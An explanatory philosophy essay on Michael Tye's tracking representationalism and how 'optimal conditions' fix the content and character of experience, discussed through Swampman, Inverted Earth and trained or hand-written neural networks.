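# Optimal tracking conditions for artificial systems and the role of the training distribution

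## How Tye's theory fixes what an experience represents and what it is like

According to tracking representationalism, a theory of consciousness, what an experience is like depends on what it represents, and it represents whatever it tracks in the surroundings when conditions are right. The philosophers most closely associated with the theory are Fred Dretske, William Lycan and Michael Tye. Tye's version relies on optimal conditions, which for an animal are roughly the ones its senses evolved to work in. On this version, an animal's visual state represents red if, in optimal conditions, the state would occur when and only when something red is there, and because the red thing is there.

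Artificial neural networks come from training on examples rather than from evolution, and people usually train them with some use in mind. The training examples, the intended use and the environment where a network ends up can differ a good deal. Whether any network has experiences is an open question, but on Tye's account, what its experiences would be like if it had any depends on which conditions are optimal for it. Tye developed the account for animals, so applying it to networks takes some reconstruction.

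### Character and content

When a person looks at a ripe tomato on a table, the tomato looks red to them. What it is like for the tomato to look red differs from what it is like for a lime to look green, and philosophers call this quality of an experience its phenomenal character. The experience also represents the table as having something red and round on it, and what an experience represents is its content. In *Another Look at Representationalism About Pain*, Tye ties content to accuracy by saying that an experience is accurate if the world is the way the experience represents it, and inaccurate otherwise.

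In *Novel Colours and the Content of Experience*, Macpherson (2003) states the central claim of representationalism, which is that the phenomenal character of an experience is its content, so any difference in what two experiences are like is a difference in what they represent.

The usual argument for this starts from introspection. *Tracking representationalism* (Bourget and Mendelovici 2013) retells Gilbert Harman's example of Eloise looking at a tree. She notices the green of the leaves and the brown of the trunk, and both seem to belong to the tree. When she turns her attention to the experience itself, she finds no further quality. Tye adds that character and content vary together. If the experience represents the tomato as having a different colour, what the experience is like changes too. Amy Kind and Brian Loar dispute the introspective report, because they think that with some effort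 one can notice qualities of the experience itself.

Hallucination also makes the view appealing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000), one man sees a real tomato and another hallucinates one just like it. Both have a red patch in their visual field, but the hallucinating man has nothing red in front of him or in his brain. A representationalist can explain this by saying that both experiences represent a red tomato and that the hallucination is inaccurate.

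The theory can explain phenomenal character only if red is something other than a way of looking. Otherwise, as Macpherson explains, the theory would be circular. If red is the disposition of objects to produce a certain kind of experience, and that kind of experience is the one that represents red, then each half of the theory presupposes the other. Tye therefore treats colours as properties that surfaces have whether or not anyone looks at them. Some representationalists guess that these properties are types of surface reflectance, meaning the percentage of light that a surface reflects at each wavelength.

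Representing red is also not enough for an experience of red. A word tapped out in Morse code can represent red, as can a long-held belief that tomatoes are red, which a person rarely thinks about, and early visual processing that occurs without awareness. Tye adds three conditions to exclude such cases. The state must be poised, meaning that it is ready to directly affect what the subject believes and wants. Its content must be abstract, meaning that it concerns general features such as red and round rather than a particular tomato, so a hallucination can have the same content. The content must also be nonconceptual, so that a person can experience a shade without having a concept of it, though Bourget and Mendelovici observe that Tye gives no precise account of this condition. These three conditions distinguish conscious states from other states. Content alone determines how conscious states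 differ from one another, so what a network's experience would be like depends on its content.

### Tye's definition of representation

What makes a state of a brain represent red in the first place? Tye's answer stands on page 136 of *Consciousness, Color, and Content* (2000). In slightly simplified wording, a state S of a creature c represents that P just in case, if optimal conditions were to obtain:

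1. S would occur in c if and only if P were the case, and
2. S would occur in c because P is the case.

In Tye's theory, content belongs to a type of state, and each single occurrence, or token, inherits it. Gray (2019), in *On the Content and Character of Pain Experience*, describes the view as holding that a particular experience is a particular neural state, which represents what it does because it is of a certain type. A token can therefore keep its content even when conditions are not optimal.

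The phrase "if optimal conditions were to obtain" makes the definition hypothetical, so the creature need not be in optimal conditions now, or even most of the time. Someone who had worked for years in a room with tinted windows would still have visual states that represent whatever those states would track outside the room. How often something causes a state does not in itself determine the state's content. The most common cause may be irrelevant to the content if it is common only in poor conditions.

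Tye's definition needs the reference to optimal conditions to explain how an experience can be mistaken. Ripe tomatoes in daylight cause a certain visual state, R, and a white plate under a red lamp causes R as well. The plate looks red but is white, so the experience is mistaken. Without the reference to optimal conditions, R could not represent red, because R sometimes occurs when nothing red is there. It would instead represent the property that does accompany it, "red, or white and under a red lamp". The plate has that property, so R would be accurate. Any other illusion that produces R would add another alternative to the list, so R could never be wrong. If such either-or properties did not count as contents, no property would fit, and R would have no content and so still could not be mistaken.

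Restoring the requirement of optimal conditions gives the correct result. In daylight, with healthy eyes and no lamp, R occurs only with red things, so R represents red. R also represents red under the lamp, where it misrepresents the plate. Since an experience's character is its content, the plate looks to the viewer just as a tomato does.

The "if and only if" clause means that, in optimal conditions, S occurs whenever P holds and never occurs otherwise. Both P (something red in front of the viewer, not in the next room) and the conditions (eyes open, object in view) have to be specified sensibly. Even then, the clause allows no mistakes in optimal conditions. If a state misfires once in a thousand cases under some set of conditions, those conditions as they stand cannot give it the intended content. Assigning that content would require saying which of the thousand cases to exclude and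 why.

The "because" clause deals with properties that always occur together. Adam Pautz gives an example in the comments on a blog post by Martinez, *Tye's new take on pain*. Suppose that all red things happen to be radioactive, and that someone builds a simple light detector that beeps in front of them. The beep correlates perfectly with both redness and radioactivity. To find out which one causes the beep, Pautz imagines removing the radioactive material and leaving the colour. The detector still beeps, so on a tracking theory the beep represents red. Pautz insists that the comparison case need not fall within the design conditions. This is a significant concession, because it means that one may have to look at cases outside optimal conditions to learn what a state tracks within them.

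Tye also uses the clause to argue against either-or contents. As Gray reports the argument, a state might occur whenever one of two properties is present, but each time it is caused by one property or the other, so the either-or property causes nothing. The theory would be hard to maintain without some such restriction, because it identifies a state's content with its character. If two properties qualified equally well as the content of one state, there would be no single answer to what that state is like.

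Two difficulties with "because" remain. A tomato causes R through reflected light and retinal activity, and in good conditions all of these correlate with R about equally well. Why should R represent the tomato's colour and not the state of the retina? Gray discusses a version of this problem for the nerve endings involved in pain, and holds that when a suitable distant cause is available, anyone who prefers the nearer one must justify that choice. That seems a reasonable default, though it adds to the definition. Pautz's other worry is that what counts as an explanation depends on people's interests and background knowledge. A definition of representation that uses "because" may then explain representation in terms of itself.

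On Dretske's rival account, a state represents P if it has the function of indicating P, and experiences get that function from evolution. Tye's two clauses instead concern what would covary with what, so history matters only if it helps determine which conditions are optimal.

### What makes conditions optimal

"Optimal" is an evaluative word. If it meant "such that the state is accurate", the definition would be circular, since accuracy is part of what it has to explain. Martinez points out that a theory of this kind is naturalistic only once someone replaces the word with a non-evaluative description.

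Brian Cutter and Tye offered a replacement in *Tracking Representationalism and the Painfulness of Pain* (2011). In the wording that Gray quotes, optimal conditions for vision are those that the visual system was designed to operate in, either by natural selection or by "some analogous process in the course of ontogenic development", meaning the development of the individual rather than the species. Cutter and Tye apply the same account to the other senses and to pain. Martinez quotes an earlier version of the passage, which has "conditions of the sort" that the system was designed for. A sort of condition includes occasions that never happened, such as someone seeing, in ordinary daylight, a tomato that nobody has yet grown.

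The part about natural selection is the more familiar. Colour vision spread among our ancestors because it worked in the circumstances they lived in, and those circumstances are what it is "for". An account based only on selection would leave out Swampman, an imaginary molecule-for-molecule copy of a conscious being that forms by chance in a swamp. Speaks (2009) notes in *Inverted earth* that Tye had already adopted a mixed account for this reason in 1995.

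The part about development allows the theory to apply to systems that never evolved. An infant's visual system is unfinished at birth, and its connections keep adjusting to what the infant sees. If such adjustment can help fix optimal conditions, then a system can acquire them within its own lifetime, from its own encounters with the world. Training a neural network also shapes an individual system through its encounters with examples, and it keeps the changes that improve performance, much as selection keeps the variants that do well. So there is a fair case that training is an analogous process.

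The analogy between training and evolution has a weakness, however. People choose a network's training examples and measure of success for their own purposes, whereas an animal's visual system was "designed" only in a manner of speaking. A network therefore has designers as well as a design history, and what the designers wanted may not match what that history contained.

### Training, and three candidates for a network's optimal conditions

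A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A photograph goes in as a list of pixel values. Each layer of the calculation turns one list of numbers into another, and these intermediate numbers are called activations. The last layer gives an answer, such as the probability that the photograph shows a ripe tomato. Before training, the weights are more or less random and the answers are useless.

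Training improves them in small steps. A program runs an example through the network, compares the answer with the correct one and computes a single number L, the loss, which is higher the worse the answer. For each weight w the program then works out how a slight change would affect the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

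Here η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. After very many steps the weights reach values at which the loss is low on average over the examples. (Language models learn in the same way, with a stretch of text as the input and the next word, or piece of a word, as the correct answer.)

The average is over the training distribution, which is the range of inputs on which the program adjusted the weights, together with how often each kind of input came up. The definition includes frequency because a kind of photograph that makes up half the examples changes the weights constantly, while one that appears once in a million examples has almost no effect.

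Suppose engineers train a network to check ripeness, using photographs taken from above a conveyor belt in one packing plant. Nearly all of them show a single round tomato, red or green, on black rubber. A photograph of a red billiard ball would be an off-distribution input, meaning an input of a kind that was absent or extremely rare in training. It might still produce the same pattern of activation in the middle layers that ripe tomatoes produce, and the network would then classify it as a ripe tomato. An off-distribution state, by contrast, is an internal state of a kind that no training input produced. A strange enough photograph might cause one, and so might an engineer who writes numbers directly into a middle layer. Kinds of state have to be defined fairly coarsely here, because almost every photograph produces a slightly different list of activations. It is not obvious how coarse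 the definition should be.

Tye's definition assigns content to types of state, so it matters whether the input is new or the state is. When the billiard ball produces the ripe-tomato state, one can ask whether that state's content, whatever it is, is accurate this time. If the state is of a type that training never produced, one has to ask whether it has any content at all.

Now suppose the engineers intend growers to use the checker on their phones in the field, where leaves hide part of the fruit and some varieties have stripes. There are then three candidates for the checker's optimal conditions.

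One candidate for the optimal conditions is the training distribution. On this proposal, the network's states represent what they would track across conveyor-belt photographs like those the plant supplied, in the same proportions. This proposal is the closest to Cutter and Tye's idea of a process that shapes an individual system.

Another proposal is the intended deployment setting, the conditions in which a network's makers or users mean it to work. For the ripeness checker, that is the field, with its leaves and striped tomatoes, even if its training included no photographs from a field. This proposal is a literal reading of the words "designed to operate in".

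The remaining candidate is idealized ecological conditions, meaning the system's normal surroundings with sources of error removed. The camera works, the light is good, the fruit is in plain view, and there are no wax tomatoes that the network could mistake for real ones. These conditions don't have to resemble any training photograph. This is close to what people ordinarily mean by seeing something properly.

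For a wild animal in its native habitat, the three candidates for optimal conditions hardly differ. The surroundings that shaped its eyes resemble those in which it uses them, and good viewing conditions are common in both. Tye and Cutter could therefore speak of optimal conditions for vision without choosing among the candidates. For the ripeness checker, the candidates may assign different contents to the same internal state, and on Tye's theory different contents mean different experiences, if the checker has any.

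### Which parts Tye still holds

Tye no longer accepts the physicalism of the early books. In *How Can We Tell if a Machine is Conscious?* (2026), Tye told Oppenheimer that he was once a "straightforward physicalist" but came to think, over the years, that physicalist accounts of consciousness leave something out. This change went further than an earlier one in *Consciousness Revisited*. Speaks (2015), in *Is Phenomenal Character Out There in the World?*, found it surprising that Tye's book rejected, "apparently quite dramatically", the view that character is a representational property of the experience.

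*How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Panpsychism* (2023) gives Tye's argument for the change. It describes a patient who turns up a morphine drip until pain shades into pleasure. Partway through, it may be indeterminate what the patient is feeling, but Tye thinks it is never indeterminate whether the patient is feeling anything. Tye concludes that consciousness has no borderline cases. Every plausible physical candidate for consciousness does have them. If consciousness were a neural oscillation at a particular frequency, for example, an oscillation at a very slightly different frequency would be a borderline case. Tye therefore rejects all these candidates. Tye also finds it hard to believe that something so sharp appeared suddenly during evolution, and concludes that a basic ingredient of it, written "consciousness*", was always present in the smallest constituents of matter. A brain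 state acquires this ingredient when it enters the global workspace, a central store whose contents are available for report, reasoning and planning. The argument depends mostly on the premise that consciousness has no borderline cases, which plenty of philosophers would dispute, including David Papineau, whom Tye cites as an opponent.

In his 2023 essay, Tye keeps much of the step from character to content. He holds that an experience of red is a conscious* state that represents red, and that representing red gives it its specific character. He no longer holds that representing something in the right physical or functional way is all there is to being conscious. He still requires experiences to be poised, since he told Oppenheimer that they are "cognitively poised". In the same interview, he said that machines can be conscious, and that judging whether a robot feels pain would require finding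 out whether it forms internal representations or merely behaves in a statistical way.

Tye's 2023 essay does not discuss tracking or optimal conditions, and it neither reaffirms nor withdraws his 2000 definition of content in terms of tracking. The full reductive programme, which explains consciousness by representation and representation by a physical relation, now belongs to the tradition of Dretske and Lycan. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and David Papineau have defended accounts of representation based on biological function, which could replace Tye's definition in that programme.

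Tye now traces borderline cases of character, such as the feeling halfway between pain and pleasure, to indeterminacy in what the experience represents. A state with indeterminate content could therefore be definitely conscious while what it is like remained indeterminate. A state with no content would not be an experience at all, because on the 2023 account a conscious state has to be conscious* and also represent something.

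## Swampman: optimal conditions for a creature that nothing designed

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp while, by coincidence, nearby matter rearranges itself into a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and goes on writing philosophy papers. He has no ancestors and was never an infant.

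Neither natural selection nor individual development designed Swampman's visual system, so it has no optimal conditions under Cutter and Tye's wording. If that wording is the whole account, no state of his brain represents anything, and he has no conscious experience when he looks at a tomato, even though his brain is doing exactly what Davidson's would have done.

*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor, 1998) gives an example that helps explain why some philosophers accept this. A man has a heart attack, and at that moment a chance duplicate of him appears, also clutching its chest. The man's heart is failing, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping blood and his has stopped doing it properly. Nothing favoured the duplicate's organ for anything, so it is not supposed to do anything and nothing has gone wrong with it. Perceptual error is similar on this view, since a visual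 state can be mistaken only if it is supposed to indicate something.

Dretske, whose theory relies on evolved functions, accepted that accidental duplicates have no experiences. Macpherson (2005) writes in *Colour Inversion Problems for Representationalism* that most philosophers would think this result refutes the theory. She also reports Sydney Shoemaker's argument that if such creatures are possible, nobody can know that they are not one, because Swampman would believe that he was conscious just as everyone else does. Macpherson doesn't find this persuasive, since people may know their own experiences by direct acquaintance.

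### Tye's account without design

Tye wanted his theory to allow that Swampman has experiences. In his mixed 1995 account, evolutionary history settles the content of an evolved creature's states, while the content of Swampman's states depends on what normally causes them in his present surroundings. Ned Block objected by imagining that scientists move Swampman to Inverted Earth, a planet where everything has the colour complementary to its colour on Earth, and put colour-inverting lenses in his eyes on the way. The normal causes of his states would change, so on Tye's account their content would change in time too, although he would notice no difference.

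Tye (1998), in *Inverted earth, swampman, and representationalism*, answered that conditions are not optimal while the lenses are in, so what the states track then does not affect their content. In a passage quoted in Macpherson's doctoral thesis, Tye writes of a human traveller that the scientists "have tampered with his visual transducers", the parts of the eye that turn light into nerve signals, and have never restored the system to its "initial, natural state". Speaks explains that Tye, in his 2000 book, looked for an account of optimal conditions that would also cover Swampman. For both Davidson and Swampman, the optimal conditions would be those of looking at things on Earth without lenses.

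In *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth*, Bartlett calls Tye's later view a "mixed covariation-etiological theory" ("etiological" means concerned with causal history). Dretske considers only the surroundings in which a creature's ancestors evolved. For Tye, those surroundings matter if the creature had ancestors, but a creature without ancestors can still have optimal conditions.

Explaining why lens-free viewing is optimal is harder for Swampman than for Davidson. Calling an eye "tampered" with or "natural" suggests that there is a way it is supposed to be, and for Davidson natural selection determines what that is. For Swampman, the only basis is that he happened to start without lenses. Speaks asks whether Tye's account could extend to a duplicate who materializes on Inverted Earth with the lenses already in. Nobody has tampered with this duplicate's eyes, and the lenses are as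 much a part of its initial state as its corneas.

### True beliefs and flourishing

To answer Speaks's question, Tye would need a description of optimal conditions that doesn't rely on design or tampering. He could define them as the conditions in which a creature's experiences lead it to true beliefs, or as those in which the creature flourishes. Both definitions have problems, which leaves him with a dilemma.

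The duplicate born with lenses looks at a fire hydrant, which is green on Inverted Earth. The lenses invert the light, so the duplicate goes into R, the state that ripe tomatoes cause in ordinary people, and forms a belief that it expresses by saying "that's red". Suppose this belief takes its content from R. If R represents green, the belief is that the hydrant is green, which is true, so having the lenses in is optimal. If R represents red, the belief is false and having the lenses in is not optimal. We therefore have to know what R represents to find out which conditions are optimal, but the point of identifying optimal conditions was to find out what R represents. An ordinary speaker's beliefs might get their content from a linguistic community instead, but a newly formed duplicate doesn't have one.

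Flourishing avoids the circle, because one can tell whether a creature is fed and safe without knowing what its states represent. Suppose, then, that conditions are optimal when the creature's states lead it to behave in ways that meet its needs. Like Davidson, the duplicate is disposed to pick a tomato when it is in R. How well it does depends on the planet and the lenses together:

| Planet | Lenses | What R tracks | Result |
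|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | Out | Red | It picks ripe tomatoes |
| Earth | In | Green | It picks unripe tomatoes |
| Inverted Earth | In | Green | It picks ripe tomatoes, which are green there |
| Inverted Earth | Out | Red | It picks unripe tomatoes, which are red there |

The creature flourishes in two of these situations, and R tracks red in one and green in the other. Nothing in the idea of flourishing favours either, so R's content is indeterminate between red and green. On Tye's theory, what it is like to be in R is then also indeterminate.

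Tye could accept some indeterminacy of character, as he now does for the feeling halfway between pain and pleasure, but that feeling lies on a scale between two others. It is much harder to imagine an experience that is indeterminate between red and green. Macpherson similarly finds no plausible candidate for what an experience indeterminate between blue and yellow would be like. Alternatively, Tye could count only the creature's actual situation. R would then represent green for the duplicate born with lenses and red for the one born on Earth without them, so two creatures with identical brains would have opposite colour experiences because of where they appeared. Someone who already thinks that character depends on the surroundings can consistently hold this view, but it gives up the idea that lens-free viewing is optimal for every duplicate of Davidson.

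Different lenses raise another problem. Suppose a Swampman materializes with lenses that randomly change the light from yellow things, sometimes to the light that normally comes from red things and sometimes to the light from green things. The lenses also make red and green things look grey. When he looks at a yellow wall, he switches between R and G, the state that green leaves cause in ordinary people. He flourishes on yellow fruit, which he picks whenever he is in either state. If a state represents whatever causes it when the creature is flourishing, R and G both represent yellow. They should then have the same character, so the wall's colour should seem constant to him, even while he reports that it is flashing red and green.

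The lenses provide a mechanism for an argument in *Conflicts between internalism about phenomenal character, externalism about content, and intentionalism* (Speaks, 2009). Speaks imagines a subject for whom the brain states behind red and green experiences both indicate orange, and concludes that theories that define content by what would cause a state in optimal conditions must be false. Tye's definition is stricter because it has an "if and only if" clause. Yellow is often present without R, and often without G, so neither state represents yellow, and therefore neither represents any colour. If blue things still cause a single state reliably, a screen that changes from blue to yellow would first look blue to this Swampman and then stop looking coloured. Speaks finds a result of this kind hard to believe.

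One could also treat R and G as a single type of state. That type covaries perfectly with yellow, and each token of it would inherit the content yellow, so the wall would again look unchanging. The answer therefore depends on how finely one divides up states, which Tye's definition does not specify.

Speaks's argument assumes that what an experience is like depends only on the subject's internal make-up and the laws of nature. He thinks this is obviously true, though he admits it is not easy to argue for. Tye rejects it, but his rejection is harder to defend here than in the case of two creatures on different planets, because R and G alternate within one creature, which notices the difference and can report it. According to Macpherson, Tye wants to hold that within a single setting nobody could fail to notice a change in the character of their experience. Tye would now also have to allow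 that someone could seem to notice a dramatic change when there was none.

### Content that arrives with feedback

Some philosophers require a history but allow it to be very short. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, bases representation partly on functions that have been stabilized by natural selection, by an organism's own persistence, or by learning with feedback. The last two can begin as soon as Swampman exists. He sees a tomato, eats it, and is more inclined to eat the next one because of how the first turned out. On this view, he starts without content and acquires it as feedback stabilizes his behaviour.

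Lalor thinks Swampman's states could acquire content within seconds. For example, his hand might start to move as if to wave away a fly. He would soon stop if no fly were there, so if he continues, he does so because of the fly, and by then the states controlling his hand are about it. Lalor thinks some contact of this kind is necessary, so a Swampman who jumped from planet to planet too fast to complete a single act of perception would have no content.

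The appeal to feedback also gives an answer for the duplicate born on Inverted Earth with lenses. Green tomatoes nourish it and reinforce its response to R, so R comes to represent green. The drawback is that Swampman has no experiences at first. If he burned his hand in his first moments, he would scream as Davidson would have, but feel nothing. Shea also deliberately sets consciousness aside, so applying his account of representation to experience requires a further argument.

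Tye has a more specific reason to hesitate. Feedback stabilizes behaviour by degrees, and there may be no exact moment at which a state begins to represent something. His 2023 essay holds that conscious states must represent something and that consciousness has no borderline cases. If both claims are right, Swampman's states cannot change gradually from representing nothing to representing red, unless he was already conscious because of some other state.

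### Functions that need no history

Other philosophers want Swampman to have content from his first moment, and they define functions by what a system is disposed to do now. Suppose a certain brain state occurs in a toad when prey is near. In Timothy Schroeder's theory, that state represents prey if the toad has a regulating system that would change the state whenever it failed to match the presence of prey. Bence Nanay proposes that states that guide action represent whatever they would have to carry information about to contribute to the animal's fitness. Swampman has the relevant dispositions from the start.

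*The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark, 2023) argues that ahistorical teleosemantic theories either make content too easy to lose or end up relying on history. A person's visual system corrects its states only with help from the rest of the body and the surroundings, so a blindfold stops the correction. If content depends on the actual body and surroundings, Schroeder has to conclude that a blindfolded person's visual states have lost their content, yet people can have visual hallucinations in complete darkness or with severed optic nerves.

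The natural reply is that the blindfold hides the disposition without removing it. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because it would dissolve in water under standard conditions, and standard conditions exclude cling film. Hundertmark thinks the standard conditions for vision are most plausibly a healthy eye, properly connected to the brain, in suitable surroundings, with everything working as designed. He takes design to be a historical notion, so the theory still depends on history.

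The same dilemma threatens Tye's treatment of Swampman, since "optimal conditions" have the same role there as standard conditions. If optimal conditions are whatever conditions a creature is actually in, content changes too easily. If they exclude lenses as interference, they seem to presuppose a design.

Hundertmark's argument is not conclusive, because some standard conditions have nothing to do with design. Aluminium, one of his own examples, counts as superconductive because of what it does at −271.95 °C, whether or not anyone designed it for that temperature. Perhaps the standard conditions for colour vision are those in which the eye can distinguish the most shades. This would exclude darkness and blindfolds without reference to the past. But it would not settle whether R represents red or green, because the eye can distinguish just as many shades through a perfect inverting lens.

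Hundertmark thinks the most promising solution is to assign functions to types of state or organ. Swampman's eye might then inherit its function from human eyes in general. This fits Tye's claim that content belongs to types, but it requires a reason to classify Swampman as human. Lalor points out that Swampman's resemblance to us suggests the comparison but doesn't justify it, and that we could just as well judge his organs by the standards of some other species.

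### Hand-written networks and copies

Defenders of history-based theories often reply that Swampman doesn't matter much. Lalor says that Millikan and Papineau regard their theories as empirical accounts of representation rather than analyses of the concept, so the theory should override intuitions about an imaginary creature. This reply is less convincing for artificial systems, because engineers can make networks that no training process has shaped.

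Suppose an engineer writes the ripeness checker's weights by hand. One unit adds up the red values of the central pixels and subtracts the green values, and the network outputs "ripe" if the total is high enough. The network has no training distribution, so we can't use one to define its optimal conditions. But the engineer has a purpose in mind, so we could still define them by the intended deployment setting.

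Appealing to the engineer's purpose is awkward for a theory of experience. A second engineer might type exactly the same numbers to find rust on grey pipes. The unit's high activation would then represent the red of tomatoes in one network and the brown of rust in the other. If the networks had experiences, these would differ because of what the two engineers were thinking when they typed. Shea wants to know how representations could have meanings that don't derive from an outside interpreter's understanding, and a meaning fixed by an engineer's purpose seems to derive from just that.

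Most engineers also test what they write. If the first threshold lets green tomatoes through, the engineer changes it and tries again. She keeps the version that works, which is a small process of selection by results, and the tomatoes she tests it on have a role like that of training examples. So a hand-written network usually has a history to appeal to, unless somebody got it right the first time and never checked it. It would be strange if such an unchecked network had different experiences from an identical one whose author had checked it.

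A compiled network has a similar background. Tracr, for instance, compiles short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A program might count how often a letter occurs in a string, and the programmer can say in advance which activations are meant to hold the count. The program's specification defines which strings it accepts, so the conditions the network was designed for are clear. But the compiler follows fixed rules and doesn't keep anything because it worked, so compilation itself is not analogous to natural selection. Any analogous process happened earlier, when people tested the program or the compiler.

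The closest artificial counterpart to Swampman would be a network whose random starting weights happened to match those of a fully trained one, and which nobody intended to use for anything. It would have no training history or designer's purpose, so all the difficulties about Swampman would apply to it.

An exact copy of a trained network differs from Swampman in how it came to match its original. Swampman matches Davidson by coincidence, and he would have been just the same if Davidson's brain had been different. A copied network has its weights because the original has them, and the original has them because of training, so the copy would have been different if training had gone differently. Similarly, a newborn's heart has the function of pumping blood even though selection acted on the hearts of its ancestors and never on this one. Companies run copies of the same trained network on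 many machines at once, so if copying broke the connection to training, almost no network in use would have a history to appeal to. A copy can still be put to a new use, which may give it a different intended deployment setting from the original's.

### Newton's rule and the history of robots

Tye discusses robots in his 2017 book *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs*. His example is Commander Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, whose inner states play much the same roles as a person's. Tye relies on an inference to the best explanation that he calls Newton's rule: we should suppose that like effects have like causes unless we have reason to think otherwise. If Data reacts to an injury as people do, and pain causes that reaction in people, then we have reason to think that Data is in pain.

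Hofmann (2018), in *Could robots be phenomenally conscious?*, rejects this argument. He thinks it leads to inconsistent judgements about which things are conscious. His more important objection is that the rule applies only when other things are equal, and they aren't, because robots and humans have categorically different histories.

Whether a difference in history defeats the inference depends on whether history matters to consciousness, which is what people disagree about in the case of Swampman. His history differs from Davidson's as much as any could, yet Tye thinks he has experiences. If Tye is right, Hofmann needs to explain what about a robot's history defeats the inference. Someone who agrees with Dretske about Swampman can explain this, at least for a robot whose states have acquired no functions of their own.

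A creature's history can also be evidence about whether it is conscious, even for those who think that consciousness doesn't require a history. Suppose engineers trained a robot to reproduce recordings of people reacting to injuries. The training would explain why the robot reacts as people do, whether or not it feels pain, so Newton's rule would give much weaker support to the conclusion that it does.

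## Inverted Earth: optimal conditions when the surroundings change

Swampman has no history that could determine his optimal conditions. An ordinary person does, but she might move to a place quite unlike the one where her ancestors evolved and stay for decades. Ned Block imagined such a move in 1990, and years later he imagined Swampman making the same one.

In his story, mad scientists drug a woman, insert colour-inverting lenses in her eyes and change her body's pigments so that it still looks normal to her. They take her to Inverted Earth, where everything has the complementary colour to its counterpart on Earth, and leave her in the home of her own counterpart. The sky there is yellow and ripe tomatoes are green. The inhabitants speak a language like English with the colour words swapped, so they call their yellow sky "blue". Because of the lenses, the yellow sky puts the woman's brain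 into B, the state that a blue sky caused on Earth. She wakes up, hears a neighbour remark on how blue the sky is, and agrees. She notices nothing odd, even after decades.

Block thought the essentials of the experiment were already feasible. In a passage quoted in Macpherson's *Representational Theories of Phenomenal Character* (2000), he proposes replacing the planets with two large isolated buildings and the lenses with virtual reality goggles.

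### Block's argument

Block argues that the content of the traveller's experiences changes while their phenomenal character stays the same. His argument about content follows Hilary Putnam's argument about a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. A newcomer who calls it "water" is wrong at first. After enough years of talking with the locals about it, she means that liquid by the word, and what she says is true. In the same way, Block's traveller comes to mean yellow by "blue". Block extends this to the traveller's experiences. Yellow things now normally cause B, and B leads her to believe that something yellow is in front of her, so B has come to represent yellow.

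The traveller says the sky looks just as it always did, and Block sees no reason to doubt her. If he is right, her early and late experiences of the sky have the same character but different content, so character cannot be the same thing as content. Macpherson points out that the case is also a problem for the weaker theory that content determines character, because the traveller's late experience of the sky and her old experience of a banana on Earth both represent yellow but differ in character.

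A tracking theorist can answer by denying either that the content changes or that the character stays the same. On Tye's definition, the choice depends on whether wearing the lenses on Inverted Earth ever becomes optimal for the traveller. Bain (2007), in *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases*, compares three ways of choosing the conditions in which tracking fixes content. If these are the conditions statistically typical for her, they include the lenses after fifty years, so B represents yellow. If they are the conditions her species' visual system evolved for, or those in which nobody has interfered with her eyes, B still represents blue.

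Tye has defended both answers. His 1998 article sets out both, and Macpherson reports that Tye found each plausible then. In *Consciousness, Color, and Content* (2000), he spends nearly twelve pages on what he calls a "possible hard-line" defence of the view that character changes. According to Bartlett, Tye then abandons it because he cannot say what the traveller's experiences would be like during the change. He settles in the book on the lens-free conditions that he also wanted for Swampman, so the content never changes.

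### If the original conditions stay optimal

On the view Tye settled on, B represents blue for the rest of the traveller's life, because B would track blue things if someone took the lenses out. She notices no change because her experience hasn't changed. The view also implies that she misperceives the colour of nearly everything she sees for decades, although the error never causes her any trouble.

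Macpherson objects that the traveller would also be wrong about her own experience. Tye agrees with Block that her words and beliefs adjust to her new surroundings. After forty years, when she says "the sky looks blue", she means that it looks yellow. But on Tye's view it looks blue to her. So she is wrong about how the sky looks to her at that moment, though right about its colour, and she makes the same kind of mistake about every other colour. Macpherson accepts that people make some mistakes about their experiences, but thinks that a theory should not allow errors this large and systematic.

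Perhaps the traveller means only that her experience is of the kind that "blue" things typically cause in her. Since she now uses "blue" for yellow things, what she says would be true. Macpherson replies by describing someone in a room where everything keeps changing colour, while a succession of lenses cancels out each change. The person stays in radio contact with the rest of us, looks at a tomato and says that it looks red. This report seems correct, but after long enough in the room, red things are no longer the typical cause of that experience, so the report would be false on this reading.

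A better defence is that beliefs about colour get their content from colour experience. The traveller would then go on believing that the sky is blue, and she would be wrong about the sky but right about how it looks. Macpherson concedes that this rescues the theory, but considers it a potentially radical break with Putnam and with Tyler Burge, who argued that what people mean depends partly on their linguistic community. Speaks disagrees, because Putnam and Burge claimed only that some contents depend on factors outside the person, not that all contents depend on the same ones. Speaks seems right, but the defence still has the awkward result that the traveller and her neighbours would spend decades agreeing that the sky is "blue" while meaning different colours by the word.

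Jason Ford criticizes Tye's appeal to the purpose of colour vision to explain why a person with inverted colour vision would see things incorrectly. Ford considers two people whose colour experiences are inverted relative to each other but who behave identically. Natural selection can favour one kind of vision over another only if they lead the animal to behave differently. These two people would find the same fruit and avoid the same snakes, so Ford concludes that no biologically acceptable notion of function makes one of them right and the other wrong.

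Tye could reply that only one pairing of brain states with colours actually helped our ancestors to survive, even if the opposite pairing would have worked equally well. This reply would cover Block's traveller, whose ancestors didn't wear lenses. It wouldn't settle which of two species with different pairings sees colours correctly, but both may. Bain imagines a species just like humans except that an extra layer of the cornea inverts colours. When a human and a member of this species look at a red cube, their brains are in different states, but each state tracks red in the conditions that its owner's species evolved in. Bain concludes that the cube looks red to both of them. A human who has just put on inverting lenses would be in the same brain state as the member of the other species, but the cube would look green to that human.

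### If the optimal conditions change

Suppose instead that wearing the lenses eventually becomes optimal for the traveller. B then comes to represent yellow, and the sky comes to look yellow to her. To explain why she doesn't notice, Tye says that the content of her memories changes too, so that she misremembers the sky on Earth as having looked yellow. He compares a remembered fact to a stored sentence, whose meaning changes if the meaning of one of its words changes. He suggests that a remembered image is like a grid whose cells contain symbols for colours. The symbols stay the same but come to stand for different colours, so the remembered colours change too.

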